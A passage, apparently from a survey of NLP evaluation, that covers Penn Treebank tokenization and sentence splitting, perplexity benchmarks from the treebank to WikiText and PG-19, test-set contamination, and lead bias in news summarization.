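says/VBZ Kimihide/NNP Takimura/NNP ,/, president/NN of/IN
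Mitsui/NNP group/NN 's/POS Kensetsu/NNP Engineering/NNP
Inc./NNP unit/NN ./.
```

VBZ marks a present-tense verb ending in *-s*, NNP a proper name, NN a singular noun and POS a possessive ending. The comma, the *'s* and the last full stop become separate tokens, but *Inc.* keeps its stop because it is an abbreviation in mid-sentence. The tagging program tagged *Mitsui* as a plural noun, and an annotator corrected it. The tree does not group the first three words of *Kensetsu Engineering Inc. unit*, although they form a name.

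The tokenization rules work here because the writer and editor supplied capitals, an apostrophe and a final stop. An invented restaurant review supplies none of these:

*the food was lovely but they wont take amex :( bring cash*

| Part of the review | Under rules made for edited text | Under later guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| *wont* | One token, because the script looks for *n't* with an apostrophe; no tag covers a verb plus a negation | *wo* and *nt*, tagged as a modal verb and an adverb |
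| *amex* | Probably a common noun, because capitals usually decide | A proper name, despite the lower case |
| *:(* | Two tokens, a colon and an opening bracket | One token, with a tag that depends on the project |
| *bring* | VB, with an invisible subject, if the annotator recognises a command | The same |
| End of the first sentence | No full stop, question mark or exclamation mark to go by | The annotator's judgement |

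The later guidelines came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, the organisation at the University of Pennsylvania that distributes the treebank. In *Supplementary Guidelines for ETTB 2.0*, Mott, Warner and colleagues (2009) wrote rules for English translations of Arabic and Chinese texts, some of them from the web. They told annotators to treat an unbroken run of punctuation, such as *?!* or ten exclamation marks, as one token. They also added a tag for web addresses and another, NFP, for emoticons and superfluous or decorative punctuation. The English Web Treebank follows these guidelines, with additions of its own.

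Text messages needed further rules. Mott, Laury and colleagues (2013), in *SMS/Chat Treebank Guidelines*, called their policy "editorial", meaning that annotators reconstruct what the writer intended. They split *Annes dog* into *Anne*, *s* and *dog*, and *wont* fits the same pattern. They tagged *tho* and *abt* as if the writer had spelled *though* and *about*, and gave emoticons the new tag EMO. The same sad face is tagged NFP in a web review and EMO in a text message, so a tagger trained on one corpus and tested on the other would lose points on every emoticon simply because the tags differ.

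The sentence boundary is the hardest part of the review to settle. Under the message guidelines, two complete sentences stay in one tree if the writer put no sentence-final punctuation between them. The number of sentences therefore depends on whether the annotator treats *:(* as a full stop.

Bies, Mott and colleagues (2012) report in *English Web Treebank* that the consortium had relied almost entirely on software to find sentence boundaries in earlier English treebanks. Those texts came from careful editors or translators, whose line breaks were a reliable starting point. Web writers' line breaks were less dependable, so the team wrote new guidelines for dividing web text into sentences. The resulting corpus has 254,830 tokens in 16,624 sentences, an average of 15.3 tokens per sentence, compared with about 24 in the *Journal*.

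### When the *Journal* itself changed

The Linguistic Data Consortium also changed its rules for hyphens. *New York-based* had been two tokens, *New* and *York-based*, which split the city's name. It is now four: *New*, *York*, the hyphen and *based*. *Elementary-school-age* becomes five tokens, although *e-mail* and words with prefixes such as *anti-* stay whole. The consortium added a label, NML, for groups inside a noun phrase, such as *Hong Kong* in *the Hong Kong economy*. This partly fixes the flat structure that Vadas and Curran criticised.

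OntoNotes, a later corpus that combines *Journal* stories with broadcast, web and telephone text, uses the newer rules. Bies, Mott and Warner (2015), in *English News Text Treebank*, then applied them to the whole parsed *Journal*. The total rose from the 1,173,750 tokens that Dridan and Oepen counted to 1,203,648, with no news added. Most of the almost 30,000 extra tokens presumably came from splitting hyphenated words. The project left most of the original part-of-speech errors in place because correcting them all was beyond its scope.

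Researchers now had two versions of the standard test set, which produced different scores. Øvrelid and Skjærholt (2012), in *Lexical categories for improved parsing of web data*, trained the same parser separately for each. It linked and labelled 89.83% of words correctly in the original section 23 and 89.27% in the OntoNotes version. When a program supplied the tags instead of annotators, the figures were 87.83% and 86.24%. Tokenization can't account for the whole difference, because OntoNotes contains only part of section 23 and the ready-made tagger didn't know the new hyphen tag. Still, a gap of half a point to a point and a half is as large as many reported advances in parsing, so comparing scores means little unless both come from the same version.

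### How well programs find sentences

A sentence splitter must distinguish full stops that end sentences from those that don't. Reynar and Ratnaparkhi's *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Identifying Sentence Boundaries* gives the example *ANLP Corp. chairman Dr. Smith resigned.*, in which only the last of the three full stops ends the sentence. Their 1997 program examined each full stop, question mark and exclamation mark along with the neighbouring words, and estimated the probability that a sentence ended there. They trained it on 39,441 *Journal* sentences. One version used hand-made lists of titles such as *Dr.* and company endings such as *Corp.*, while a more portable version learned its abbreviations from the training text.

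| Version | Accuracy on the *Journal* | Accuracy on Brown | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lists for financial news | 98.8% | 97.9% | 77% |
| Portable | 98.0% | 97.5% | 25% |

The last column shows the generalization gap, which is the increase in error rate on text unlike the training data, as a percentage of the original error rate. The version with lists made 372 errors on 32,173 punctuation marks in the *Journal* (1.16%) and 1,256 on 61,282 in Brown (2.05%), a gap of 77%. The specialised version has the wider gap but did better on both corpora, so a small gap doesn't by itself make a system the better choice. Guessing a boundary at every mark gave 64.0% accuracy on the *Journal*, which makes either score look impressive.

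These percentages count only punctuation marks. Read, Dridan and colleagues found in *Sentence Boundary Detection* (2012) that 8% of sentences in four edited corpora end in something other than a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. They therefore treated every character position as a possible boundary and scored programs by F1, so a missed boundary lowers the score whatever character comes before it. Splitta, whose developer had reported a 0.36% error rate on Brown's full stops, got an F1 of 95.4 on that corpus. The table gives each program's best result after some adjustment of the input.

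| Program | *Journal* | Brown | Sherlock Holmes stories | Biomedical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitta | 99.2 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 99.0 |
| MxTerminator (Reynar and Ratnaparkhi's) | 98.5 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Punkt | 98.3 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| tokenizer (hand-written rules) | 99.2 | 96.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 |

Splitta's performance drops the most from the *Journal* to other text, and Read and colleagues suspect that its developer tuned it too closely to news. But all four programs, including the rule-based one, do worst on Brown, so Brown may be harder to divide into sentences regardless of what a program learned from. Punkt, which learns abbreviations from text without marked sentence boundaries, does better on the detective stories than on the *Journal*.

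Typography can matter more than genre or training. CoreNLP scored 72.1 on the Sherlock Holmes stories, and 98.3 after Read and colleagues converted the curly quotation marks and forced a sentence boundary at every paragraph break. They also found that programs did worse on user-generated web text but could recover much of the loss by using a page's mark-up, which records its layout.

### Text without punctuation or capitals

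Sentence splitters do worst when a writer leaves out the marks they rely on. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) reports that Splitta, CoreNLP and Elephant, a program that learns boundaries character by character, often miss a boundary with no punctuation, even where the method doesn't formally require any. Mott and Warner's team normally used capitals to separate proper names from common nouns, but warned that capitals are less reliable in web text. Petrov and McDonald list inconsistent capitals and punctuation among the reasons parsers trained on the *Journal* fail on the web. The version of the *Journal* that researchers use for language modelling has no capitals, so models trained on it can't learn from them.

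*Segment Any Text* (Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the dependence on punctuation and capital letters. Its model first learns to predict where line breaks fall in web text in 85 languages, which needs no human annotation. In a tenth of the examples, the team deletes all punctuation and lower-cases every letter. The model then trains on sentences with known boundaries, some of them corrupted with doubled punctuation or missing spaces to resemble tweets and forum posts. It beat earlier splitters across eight corpora, as well as two large language models of the time, Command R and Llama 3 8B. Sixteen example sentences can be enough to adapt it to a new kind of text. This matters because the team's tests also counted a verse of a song as a "sentence", and rules about full stops would not find those boundaries.

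Newer language models haven't made specialised sentence splitters redundant. Elkholy, Elmadani and colleagues (2026), in *Arabic Sentence Segmentation Across Genres and Punctuation Conditions*, tested both on eight genres of Arabic, in which writers often punctuate inconsistently. Under the hardest conditions, small models trained to label text and systems built on parsers both outperformed large language models. Better splitting also substantially improved parsing. Arabic punctuation differs from English, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result suggests that sentence splitting still matters even though programs have reached 99% on the *Journal*.

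### What remains when models read pieces of words

Large language models use subword pieces instead of Penn tokens. A program cuts text into these pieces largely according to which strings of characters are frequent. A common word is usually one piece and a rare name several. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, divides *won't* into *won* and *'t*. A model can process the restaurant review without anyone first deciding whether *wont* is one word or two, so chatbots no longer need the Penn rules to prepare their text.

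The rules survive in tools that label words. NLTK, a Python toolkit, includes a port of the Penn script, according to its *Tokenizers* page. A similar tool for the R programming language, *Penn Treebank Tokenizer*, requires text already split into sentences. *Changes in the English tokenizer* explains why LanguageTool, a grammar checker that also uses Penn tags, stopped splitting *doesn't* into *doesn*, an apostrophe and *t*. Splitting it into *does* and *n't* means a single rule can cover both *doesn't* and *does not*, which is a better argument for the Penn split than habit.

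Test data also follow these conventions. Universal Dependencies' *Tokenization* page explains that its English corpus took over the tokens and sentence divisions of the English Web Treebank. One change was to restore ordinary brackets, so that the smiley :-) was no longer written as :-RRB-. Under the guidelines on GUCorpling, the wiki for the GUM corpus, annotators likewise split most hyphenated words and keep web addresses whole. Anyone who tests a chatbot as a tagger on such data has to match its answers to these tokens. If the model returns one tag for *won't*, which counts as two tokens, every later tag in the sentence is one place out of line, and a comparison by position would count correct answers as wrong.

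Scoring scripts contain similar assumptions. Evalb, the usual program for computing parsing F1, ignores punctuation, which it identifies by Penn tag. If a parser tags an emoticon as a comma and the annotators didn't, evalb counts a different number of words in each version of the sentence and can't compare them. Petrov and McDonald had to modify both evalb and a second scoring script to handle the tags that programs assigned to web text. The software that converts Penn trees to word-to-word links was developed mainly on the treebank, and it misread many web lists that lacked an *and*. The organisers left those errors in the reference answers so that others could reproduce the data exactly.

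Sentence splitting is still a step in preparing text for uses such as machine translation, where a bad split can damage the result. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning scanned books in about 250 languages, splits 97.9% of the books with a modern version of Punkt, whose algorithm dates from 2006, and the rest with Frohmann and colleagues' models. Punkt's good scores on the detective stories support that choice for books, but it depends on punctuation, so it misses sentence boundaries where the scanner has lost a full stop.

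## Language modelling on a million words of news

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text, so it needs the treebank's words but not its trees. Speech recognisers use such models to choose between transcriptions that sound alike, and chatbots are built on very large ones. From 1998 onwards, researchers compared language models on the treebank's *Journal* stories, using a copy without punctuation, numerals or rare words.

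### Perplexity

Researchers score language models by perplexity, and a lower score is better. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, define it for a test text of K words as

PPL = [1/P(w₁) × 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × … × 1/P(w_K | w₁ … w_K₋₁)]^(1/K)

P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability the model gave the actual second word after reading the first. Suppose a model gives the four words of *Shares fell sharply yesterday* probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The inverses are 100, 10, 5 and 2. Their product is 10,000, and its fourth root, 10, is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If the next word is a rare surname with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity over the five words rises to about 40.

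Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. Mikolov, Deoras and their co-authors note that it can exceed 1,000 with a large vocabulary and little training data, while scores below 100 are common on easy tasks. Two scores are therefore comparable only if both models predicted the same text with the same vocabulary. Even then, a low score shows only that the model fits that text. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, argue that people don't expect a stranger to talk like a book or a newspaper, so a model can predict the treebank well without matching what listeners expect.

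### What the standard copy leaves out

Chelba and Jelinek (1998), in *Refinement of a Structured Language Model*, chose the treebank "for convenience". They wanted a test for speech recognition, and Roark's *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling* describes how they made the text more "speech-like". They removed punctuation because people don't pronounce it, replaced every number with the letter N, and replaced every word outside a 10,000-word vocabulary with a single "unknown" symbol.

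Later researchers usually credit this copy to *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010), which reports speech-recognition experiments and no treebank scores. A year later, *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* (Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues, 2011) described its processing of the treebank as "exactly the same" as earlier researchers'. The word counts support this, since the training text in the later version is only 26 words longer than Chelba and Jelinek's. Mikolov's group did make the files easy to get. For *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, for instance, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) downloaded them from Mikolov's web page.

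In the later version, all letters are lower case, a step that Roark doesn't mention, and the unknown symbol replaces 4.8% of tokens. An early training story announces Pierre Vinken's appointment to a company board. Here is a sentence from it, followed by the standard copy, with UNKNOWN standing for the symbol:

```
Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group.
mr. UNKNOWN is chairman of UNKNOWN n.v. the dutch publishing group
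```

Vinken's age, 61, becomes N in the previous sentence. Full stops inside abbreviations remain, as do dollar signs and Penn tokens such as *do n't*. A reader could easily restore the capitals and the comma, but not Vinken's name, the company's name or his age.

These losses also make prediction easier. A model that used only the frequency of the unknown symbol would give it a probability of about 0.05. Replacing the surname in the *Shares fell* example with that symbol would lower the perplexity from 40 to about 11.5. A model can therefore score well without having to predict the name of the person or company in the news. It also never has to predict how far a share price fell, because every figure is replaced by the same N. Lower-casing merges other words, such as the company Integrated and the adjective *integrated*.

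Removing punctuation and numbers also makes the grammar harder to recover. Roark's parser had a recall of 85.2% and a precision of 85.1% on the original text. Recall fell to 82.4% and precision to 82.9% when the text had no punctuation and had N in place of numbers. Cutting the vocabulary to 10,000 words lowered the scores by less than another point.

### From counting words to searching for designs

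A trigram model, one of the simplest language models, estimates a word's probability by counting how often it followed the previous two words in the training text. Chelba and Jelinek's model used a partial parse to predict each word from the main words of earlier phrases. Chelba (2000), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, found that in about 40% of predictions this model used words from further back than a trigram model can.

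A recurrent neural network reads one word at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers that can in principle carry information from any earlier word. Mikolov, Deoras and their co-authors compared such networks with many older methods and then combined them all, with some networks still learning as they processed the test text.

Zaremba and colleagues used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with memory cells whose contents it can keep, overwrite or read. Large LSTMs overfitted, learning accidents of the training text that didn't recur in the test text. Dropout reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. It had worked poorly in recurrent networks, perhaps because the noise grew as the state passed from word to word. Zaremba and colleagues therefore applied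 it only to the connections between layers, not to those between time steps.

*A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) refined dropout by dropping the same units at every word of a sequence. *Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2016) made random parts of the network's state keep their previous values. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) let the model copy a word from the previous hundred instead of predicting it from the vocabulary.

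In 2016, Zoph and Le automated the design of the network's repeating unit. Their program proposed designs, tested them on the treebank and used the results to propose better ones. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) describes the final design as the best of thousands of candidates.

| Year | System | Test perplexity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
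| 1998 | Trigram counts | 167.1 | Chelba and Jelinek |
| 1998 | Parser-based model combined with trigram counts | 147.7 | Chelba |
| 2001 | Roark's parser combined with trigram counts | 137.3 | Roark |
| 2011 | Counts of sequences of up to five words | 141.2 | Mikolov and colleagues |
| 2011 | One recurrent network | 124.7 | Mikolov and colleagues |
| 2011 | Combination of many models | 79.4 | Mikolov and colleagues |
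| 2014 | LSTM without dropout | 114.5 | Zaremba and colleagues |
| 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 78.4 | Zaremba and colleagues |
| 2014 | Average of 38 such LSTMs | 68.7 | Zaremba and colleagues |
| 2015 | LSTM with the same units dropped at every word | 73.4 | Gal and Ghahramani |
| 2016 | LSTM that can copy recent words | 70.9 | Merity and colleagues |
| 2016 | Design found by automated search | 62.4 | Melis and colleagues |
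| 2017 | Carefully tuned LSTM | 58.3 | Melis and colleagues |

The last row suggests that much of the apparent progress in network design came from better tuning. Melis and colleagues used a program to search for the best learning rate, dropout rates and similar settings separately for the ordinary LSTM, the automatically found design and the recurrent highway network. With 24 million adjustable numbers, the LSTM reached 58.3, the automatic design 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. All three beat the best scores previously published for the two newer designs, which were 62.4 and 65.4. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up might favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, which left less room for improvement.

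To measure how much chance affects a score, they also retrained the same network from different random starting points, which changed its perplexity by about 0.4. They judged a gap of 1.0 to be a robust difference between two models trained their way. Krueger and colleagues' method had improved the LSTM with dropout by exactly that much, from 78.4 to 77.4.

### WikiText

Before Melis and colleagues published their comparison, Merity and colleagues had argued for a different test. They objected that text in lower case, without punctuation and with only 10,000 different words, is unrealistic. Ordinary text has a long tail of rare words, which the treebank copy cuts off at the ten-thousandth word. The corpus was also small, and some larger alternatives had restrictive licences. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues,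 2013) offered almost a billion words of training text, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model couldn't learn to use anything from earlier in a story.

Merity and colleagues built WikiText from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". They kept capitals, punctuation, numbers and every word that occurred at least three times. The articles are whole and much longer than most of the *Journal*'s stories. The set comes in two sizes with the same 60 test articles.

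| | Penn Treebank copy | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Tokens replaced by "unknown" | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The new dataset also suited the model that Merity and colleagues were presenting. Copying helps most with rare words, such as the surname *Iverson*, which occurs only seven times in the treebank's training text. Adding the copying mechanism lowered perplexity by 12% on the treebank, from 80.6 to 70.9, and by 20% on WikiText-2, from 100.9 to 80.8. This advantage doesn't weaken their criticism, because a test without rare words can't measure how well any model handles them.

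WikiText restored the vocabulary but added little variety. Wikipedia's editors choose these articles partly for their good writing and neutral tone. A model that scores well on WikiText can predict polished informational prose, which also makes up most of the *Journal*.

### What a small training set favours

A neural network trained on less than a million words can memorise much of its training text, so methods that prevent this do well. Zaremba and colleagues' best network without dropout had only 200 units per layer, because larger ones overfitted. With dropout, they could use 1,500. Averaging ten networks without dropout gave a perplexity of 80.0, almost as good as one large network with dropout. Melis and colleagues found that using the same table of numbers to represent input and output words, which leaves the network fewer numbers to learn, lowered perplexity by about six points.

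Making good use of a million words matters less in practice when more text is available. Roark tested several language models in a speech recogniser on 213 sentences read aloud from the *Journal*. Without a language model, the recogniser got 16.8% of words wrong. A trigram model trained on the treebank reduced this only to 16.5%, Roark's parser reduced it to 15.1%, and a trigram model trained on about 40 million words reduced it to 13.7%. The experiment was small, and Roark cautioned against comparing models trained on such different amounts of text, but the result fits the common view at the time that more data mattered more than cleverer models.

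The treebank was good enough to identify some big improvements that also worked elsewhere and with more text. Mikolov, Deoras and their co-authors measured how much recurrent networks improved on five-word counts as the training text grew. The reduction in entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rose from 3.7% with 223,000 words to 8.7% with 37 million. Dropout also helped in translation, where Zaremba and colleagues trained on more than 300 million words in each language. The best dropout rate for translation was 20%, compared with 65% for their large treebank network.

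The treebank was less reliable for choosing between similar designs or settings. When Melis and colleagues trained LSTMs on WikiText-2 with the settings that had worked best on the treebank, perplexity was 10 to 14 points worse than with settings tuned for WikiText-2. With one layer each, the automatically found design trailed the LSTM by 0.2 points on the treebank and by 3.9 on WikiText-2. They suspected that the search had fitted the design to the treebank, but wanted results from deeper versions before drawing that conclusion. Thousands of trials on the same small corpus are enough to favour designs that suit its peculiarities, even if no one trains on the test sections.

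Samples from Zaremba and colleagues' large network show how narrow its knowledge was. Given the phrase *the meaning of life is* to continue, it soon produced "information and loan growth" and a "president and chief executive of the nation".

### Pretrained models and test-set contamination

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of unannotated text, ended this contest. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that GPT-2 scored 35.8 on the treebank without being trained for the task, against a previous best of 46.5. GPT-2 had learned from ordinary web pages, where *don't* is one word and the unknown symbol hardly ever appears, so the researchers first undid some of the treebank's tokenization. That step alone improved scores on test sets of this kind by 2.5 to 5 points. A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot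 Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported a score of 20.5 for GPT-3. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the older ones, because the models were trained on far more text and tested on a different version of the treebank. Even so, models trained on a broad mixture of text now predicted the *Journal* much better than models trained only on the *Journal*.

Pretraining also worsened the problem of contamination, in which a model's training data include the test text, so its score partly measures memorization. Brown and colleagues had intended to test GPT-3 on WikiText and other Wikipedia sets too, but found that its training data contained nearly all of that text. They kept the treebank as their main language-modelling test because its text predates the modern internet.

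A program that collects web text for training could pick up the Penn Treebank test text, because the standard copy was on a public web page by 2014 and others may have reposted it. Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training data for eight-word sequences from the test text. They found 0.9% of them, fewer than the 2.7% that also occur in the treebank's own training sections. GPT-2's training data is therefore unlikely to contain a full copy of the test text, but the check doesn't cover models trained later on larger collections.

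Contamination matters less when researchers compare two versions of the same model. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) shrank large language models by storing their numbers less precisely, then measured how much perplexity rose on the treebank, WikiText-2 and a sample of web text. The original and the shrunken model had learned from the same data, so any memorised test text would have helped both.

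## Document length: short news stories and long texts

Most *Journal* stories take about two minutes to read, so a system can score well on them even if it can't retain information across a longer text. Novels, contracts and reports require a longer memory. They are also organized differently from news, so methods that work on news, such as reading only the opening, can fail on them.

### How long the texts are

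Dependency length is the distance between a word and the earlier words that a reader needs to understand or predict it. Grammarians use the term more narrowly, for the distance between two grammatically linked words in a sentence. Merity and colleagues imagined a writer who introduces a new person and repeats the name two paragraphs later. By Webber's counts, a paragraph in a *Journal* news report averages about 45 words, so the dependency would be roughly 90 words long. Merity's copying model could look back 100 words, just far enough to reach the first mention.

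*Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) compares the average length of texts in four language-modelling corpora. The table shows these figures alongside Webber's for the genres in the *Journal*.

| Texts | Average length in words | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Billion Word benchmark (separate news sentences) | 27 | Rae and colleagues |
| *Journal* letters | 319 | Webber |
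| *Journal* stories, language-modelling copy | 355 | Rae and colleagues |
| *Journal* news reports | 440 | Webber |
| *Journal* summaries | 684 | Webber |
| *Journal* essays | 946 | Webber |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 3,600 | Rae and colleagues |
| PG-19 (books) | 69,000 | Rae and colleagues |

A news report averages 21 sentences. Webber's figures are averages per file, and 13 of the letter files hold several letters, so the average letter is shorter than 319 words.

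The figure of 355 words per story for the language-modelling copy is probably too low. It probably comes from dividing the words in part of the collection by the number of stories in all of it. The copy's training portion has 929,590 tokens, of which about 42,000 mark the ends of lines. Dividing the remaining 887,500 or so by 2,499, the number of stories that Marcus and colleagues selected, gives 355. But the training portion covers only 21 of the 25 sections, so its words come from fewer stories than that. Bies and colleagues count 2,312 files in the parsed *Journal*. Dividing the whole copy, about 1,037,000 words, by 2,312 gives 448, close to Webber's 440. Punctuation doesn't explain the gap between 440 and 355, because both counts leave it out. Sentences average 20.9 words in Webber's news stories and about 21 in the copy, whereas *Journal* sentences have about 24 tokens with punctuation.

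### What a short text cannot test

Suppose one language model can use only the last 500 words of a text and another can use all of it. Both can use all of a 27-word sentence from the Billion Word benchmark, and all of an average *Journal* news report. The second model's extra memory could improve its score only on texts longer than 500 words.

Longer documents don't necessarily have longer dependencies, however. The *Journal*'s market summaries are longer than its news reports, but a reader seldom needs the first item in one to understand the last. Annotation can also hide long dependencies. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) mentions a group of corpora whose annotators linked expressions for the same person or thing only within 13 sentences. A system could miss every longer link in these corpora and still get a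 perfect score.

Rae and colleagues built PG-19 so that long memory would matter. It contains 28,752 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, all published before 1919 to avoid copyright problems. They left out short texts and kept the full vocabulary, with no "unknown" symbol. The training set has almost two billion words and the test set 100 whole books. Since models now read pieces of words, Rae and colleagues defined perplexity so that the choice of pieces wouldn't affect the comparison:

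PPL = e^(L / n)

L is the sum of −ln(probability) over all the pieces in the test text, and n is the number of words. If a model splits a surname into two pieces and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the surname counts as one word with a probability of 0.05.

Rae and colleagues used PG-19 to compare two versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, which looks back at stored records of earlier words. TransformerXL discards the oldest records when its memory is full. Their own model, the Compressive Transformer, squeezes them into fewer records and keeps those for longer. Its test perplexity on PG-19 was 33.6, about 7% lower than TransformerXL's 36.3.

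That is a modest gain for books of 69,000 words, presumably because nearby words are enough to predict most of a text. On WikiText-103, longer memory helped most with rare words. The Compressive Transformer lowered perplexity by 2.6% on words that occur more than 10,000 times in the training text, and by about 20% on words that occur fewer than 100 times. Many rare words are names, which may well have appeared earlier in the text. The treebank copy replaces rare words with an "unknown" symbol, so it would hide much of this gain even if its stories were longer.

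The Compressive Transformer's perplexity was 17.1 on WikiText-103 and about twice that on PG-19. We can't tell how much of this gap comes from document length, because the old novels and histories in PG-19 also differ from Wikipedia articles in period, style and vocabulary.

### The inverted pyramid and the first three sentences

A reporter covering a council's decision to close a library usually begins with the vote, goes on to the reasons and finishes with the library's history. Journalists call this order the inverted pyramid. It lets readers stop early and editors cut from the bottom.

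The same order lets a crude method of summarizing news score well. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) trained networks on CNN and *Daily Mail* stories, which averaged 781 tokens and came with summaries averaging 56 tokens. They compared their networks with the "lead-3" baseline, which copies the first three sentences of a story. ROUGE scores measure how much a summary overlaps with the human-written one, in single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) or the longest shared sequence (ROUGE-L). METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases.

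| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 13.20 |
| Best network, which could copy words and avoided repetition | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 18.72 |
| First three sentences | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 | 22.21 |

The baseline, which used an article's opening sentences as its summary, beat the best network on every measure, although the ROUGE-L difference of 0.19 is within the scores' margin of error of 0.25. On a slightly different version of the data, a program that chose sentences from the article did little better than the baseline. Summarization researchers call this advantage of opening sentences lead bias.

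See and colleagues also found that their system scored significantly higher when they gave it only the first 400 tokens of each article than when they gave it the first 800. The cut removed about half of an average article. This is good evidence that the opening of a news story has most of what a summary needs. But networks of that period also handled long inputs poorly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

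They also attributed the baseline's strength to scoring each article against a single reference summary, although there are many reasonable ways to choose three or four highlights from a 39-sentence article. One reference read "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". A system that wrote "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would score zero because the two share no words. Copying the opening is the safest choice when a system can't guess which highlights the human chose. See and colleagues' slides describe the summaries as drawing on the whole article, which suggests that the scores rewarded lead-3 even where it missed some of the content.

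### Three texts that defeat the shortcut

Imagine that someone gives the same system a detective novel, an employment contract and a restaurant review.

Four hundred tokens are about 0.6% of a 69,000-word novel. In a murder mystery, a passage that long might describe a house, a dinner party and perhaps a body. The reader learns the murderer's name in the last chapter and needs to remember a remark from chapter three to understand its significance.

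The contract opens with the names of the parties and the date. The employee most needs to know what it costs to leave early, which is in clause 19. That clause refers to the "minimum period", which clause 1 defines, so a system has to find clause 19 and still have access to clause 1.

In a 120-word restaurant review, the writer praises the room, the waiter and the bread, then ends with *Shame that three of us were ill the next day.* A system with a 400-token limit reads every word, but a summary made of the first three sentences still recommends the restaurant. This failure comes from the order in which people write reviews, not from length, and a reviewer who put the verdict first would avoid it.

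### Whether newer models still favour openings

Current models can read far more than 400 tokens, so researchers no longer need to cut off the end of a document. They can instead check which parts of a long document end up in the summary.

*ARC* (2025) matched each summary of a legal case or scientific article to the source sentences that shared the most words with it. All the models tested drew disproportionately on the beginning and end of the input, especially for the legal cases. Human summaries of the cases didn't follow this pattern, while those of the scientific articles came closer to it. The models' bias is therefore more harmful in law, where important arguments can appear anywhere. Because the comparison applies one method to two genres, it is better evidence about genre than a single low score on legal text.

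*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found a similar gap in the middle when models extracted passages to support their summaries. Human-written summaries drew evenly on the source in every test set but one, a legal collection in which they favoured the end. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the models' bias, but it produced worse passages and citations than training on documents in their normal order.

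Language models' preference for the openings of the texts they summarise can be small. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the average similarity between a summary and the opening of its source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 across models and data sets, compared with 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Between 5.4% and 7.6% of summaries of Amazon reviews favoured the opening over the middle by at least 5%, compared with 4.0% to 6.1% for a news data set. If models were simply following the structure of the text, the bias should be stronger in news.

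*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) gives a clearer reason to think that models respond to position itself. When a model summarized several documents together, those it received first had more influence on the summary. The inverted pyramid can't justify this, because it governs the order of facts within a story, while separate documents can be put in any order. When a search engine summarizes several pages at once, the order of the pages could therefore affect what users read.

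Nobody has established how much of the bias toward openings comes from news. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports that Coelho and colleagues also found this bias in models that search web documents, and attributed it to the inverted pyramid and the training method. Another possible cause is the common practice of cutting off long training texts, so models are trained on more beginnings than ends. Scientific papers and Wikipedia articles also put their main points early, so a model could learn the bias without training on news.

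*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that later parts of long summaries tended to be less faithful to the source. This may be partly because summaries naturally leave less important material until the end, but the researchers concluded from human-written summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles that this couldn't be the whole explanation.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't settle whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same bias.

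### Following a character through a whole book

Coreference resolution, the task of linking expressions that refer to the same person or thing, directly tests the handling of long dependencies. A reader who meets *she* on page 200 of a novel may need a name from page 198 to know who she is, and a scene from page 5 to know that the name belongs to the heroine's lost sister.

Marking by hand which expressions refer to the same person or thing is slow, because annotators must keep track of everyone who has already appeared. Corpus builders have therefore tended to choose short texts or shorten long ones. *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) compares the resulting corpora. Mention distance is the average number of tokens between any two expressions for the same person or thing.

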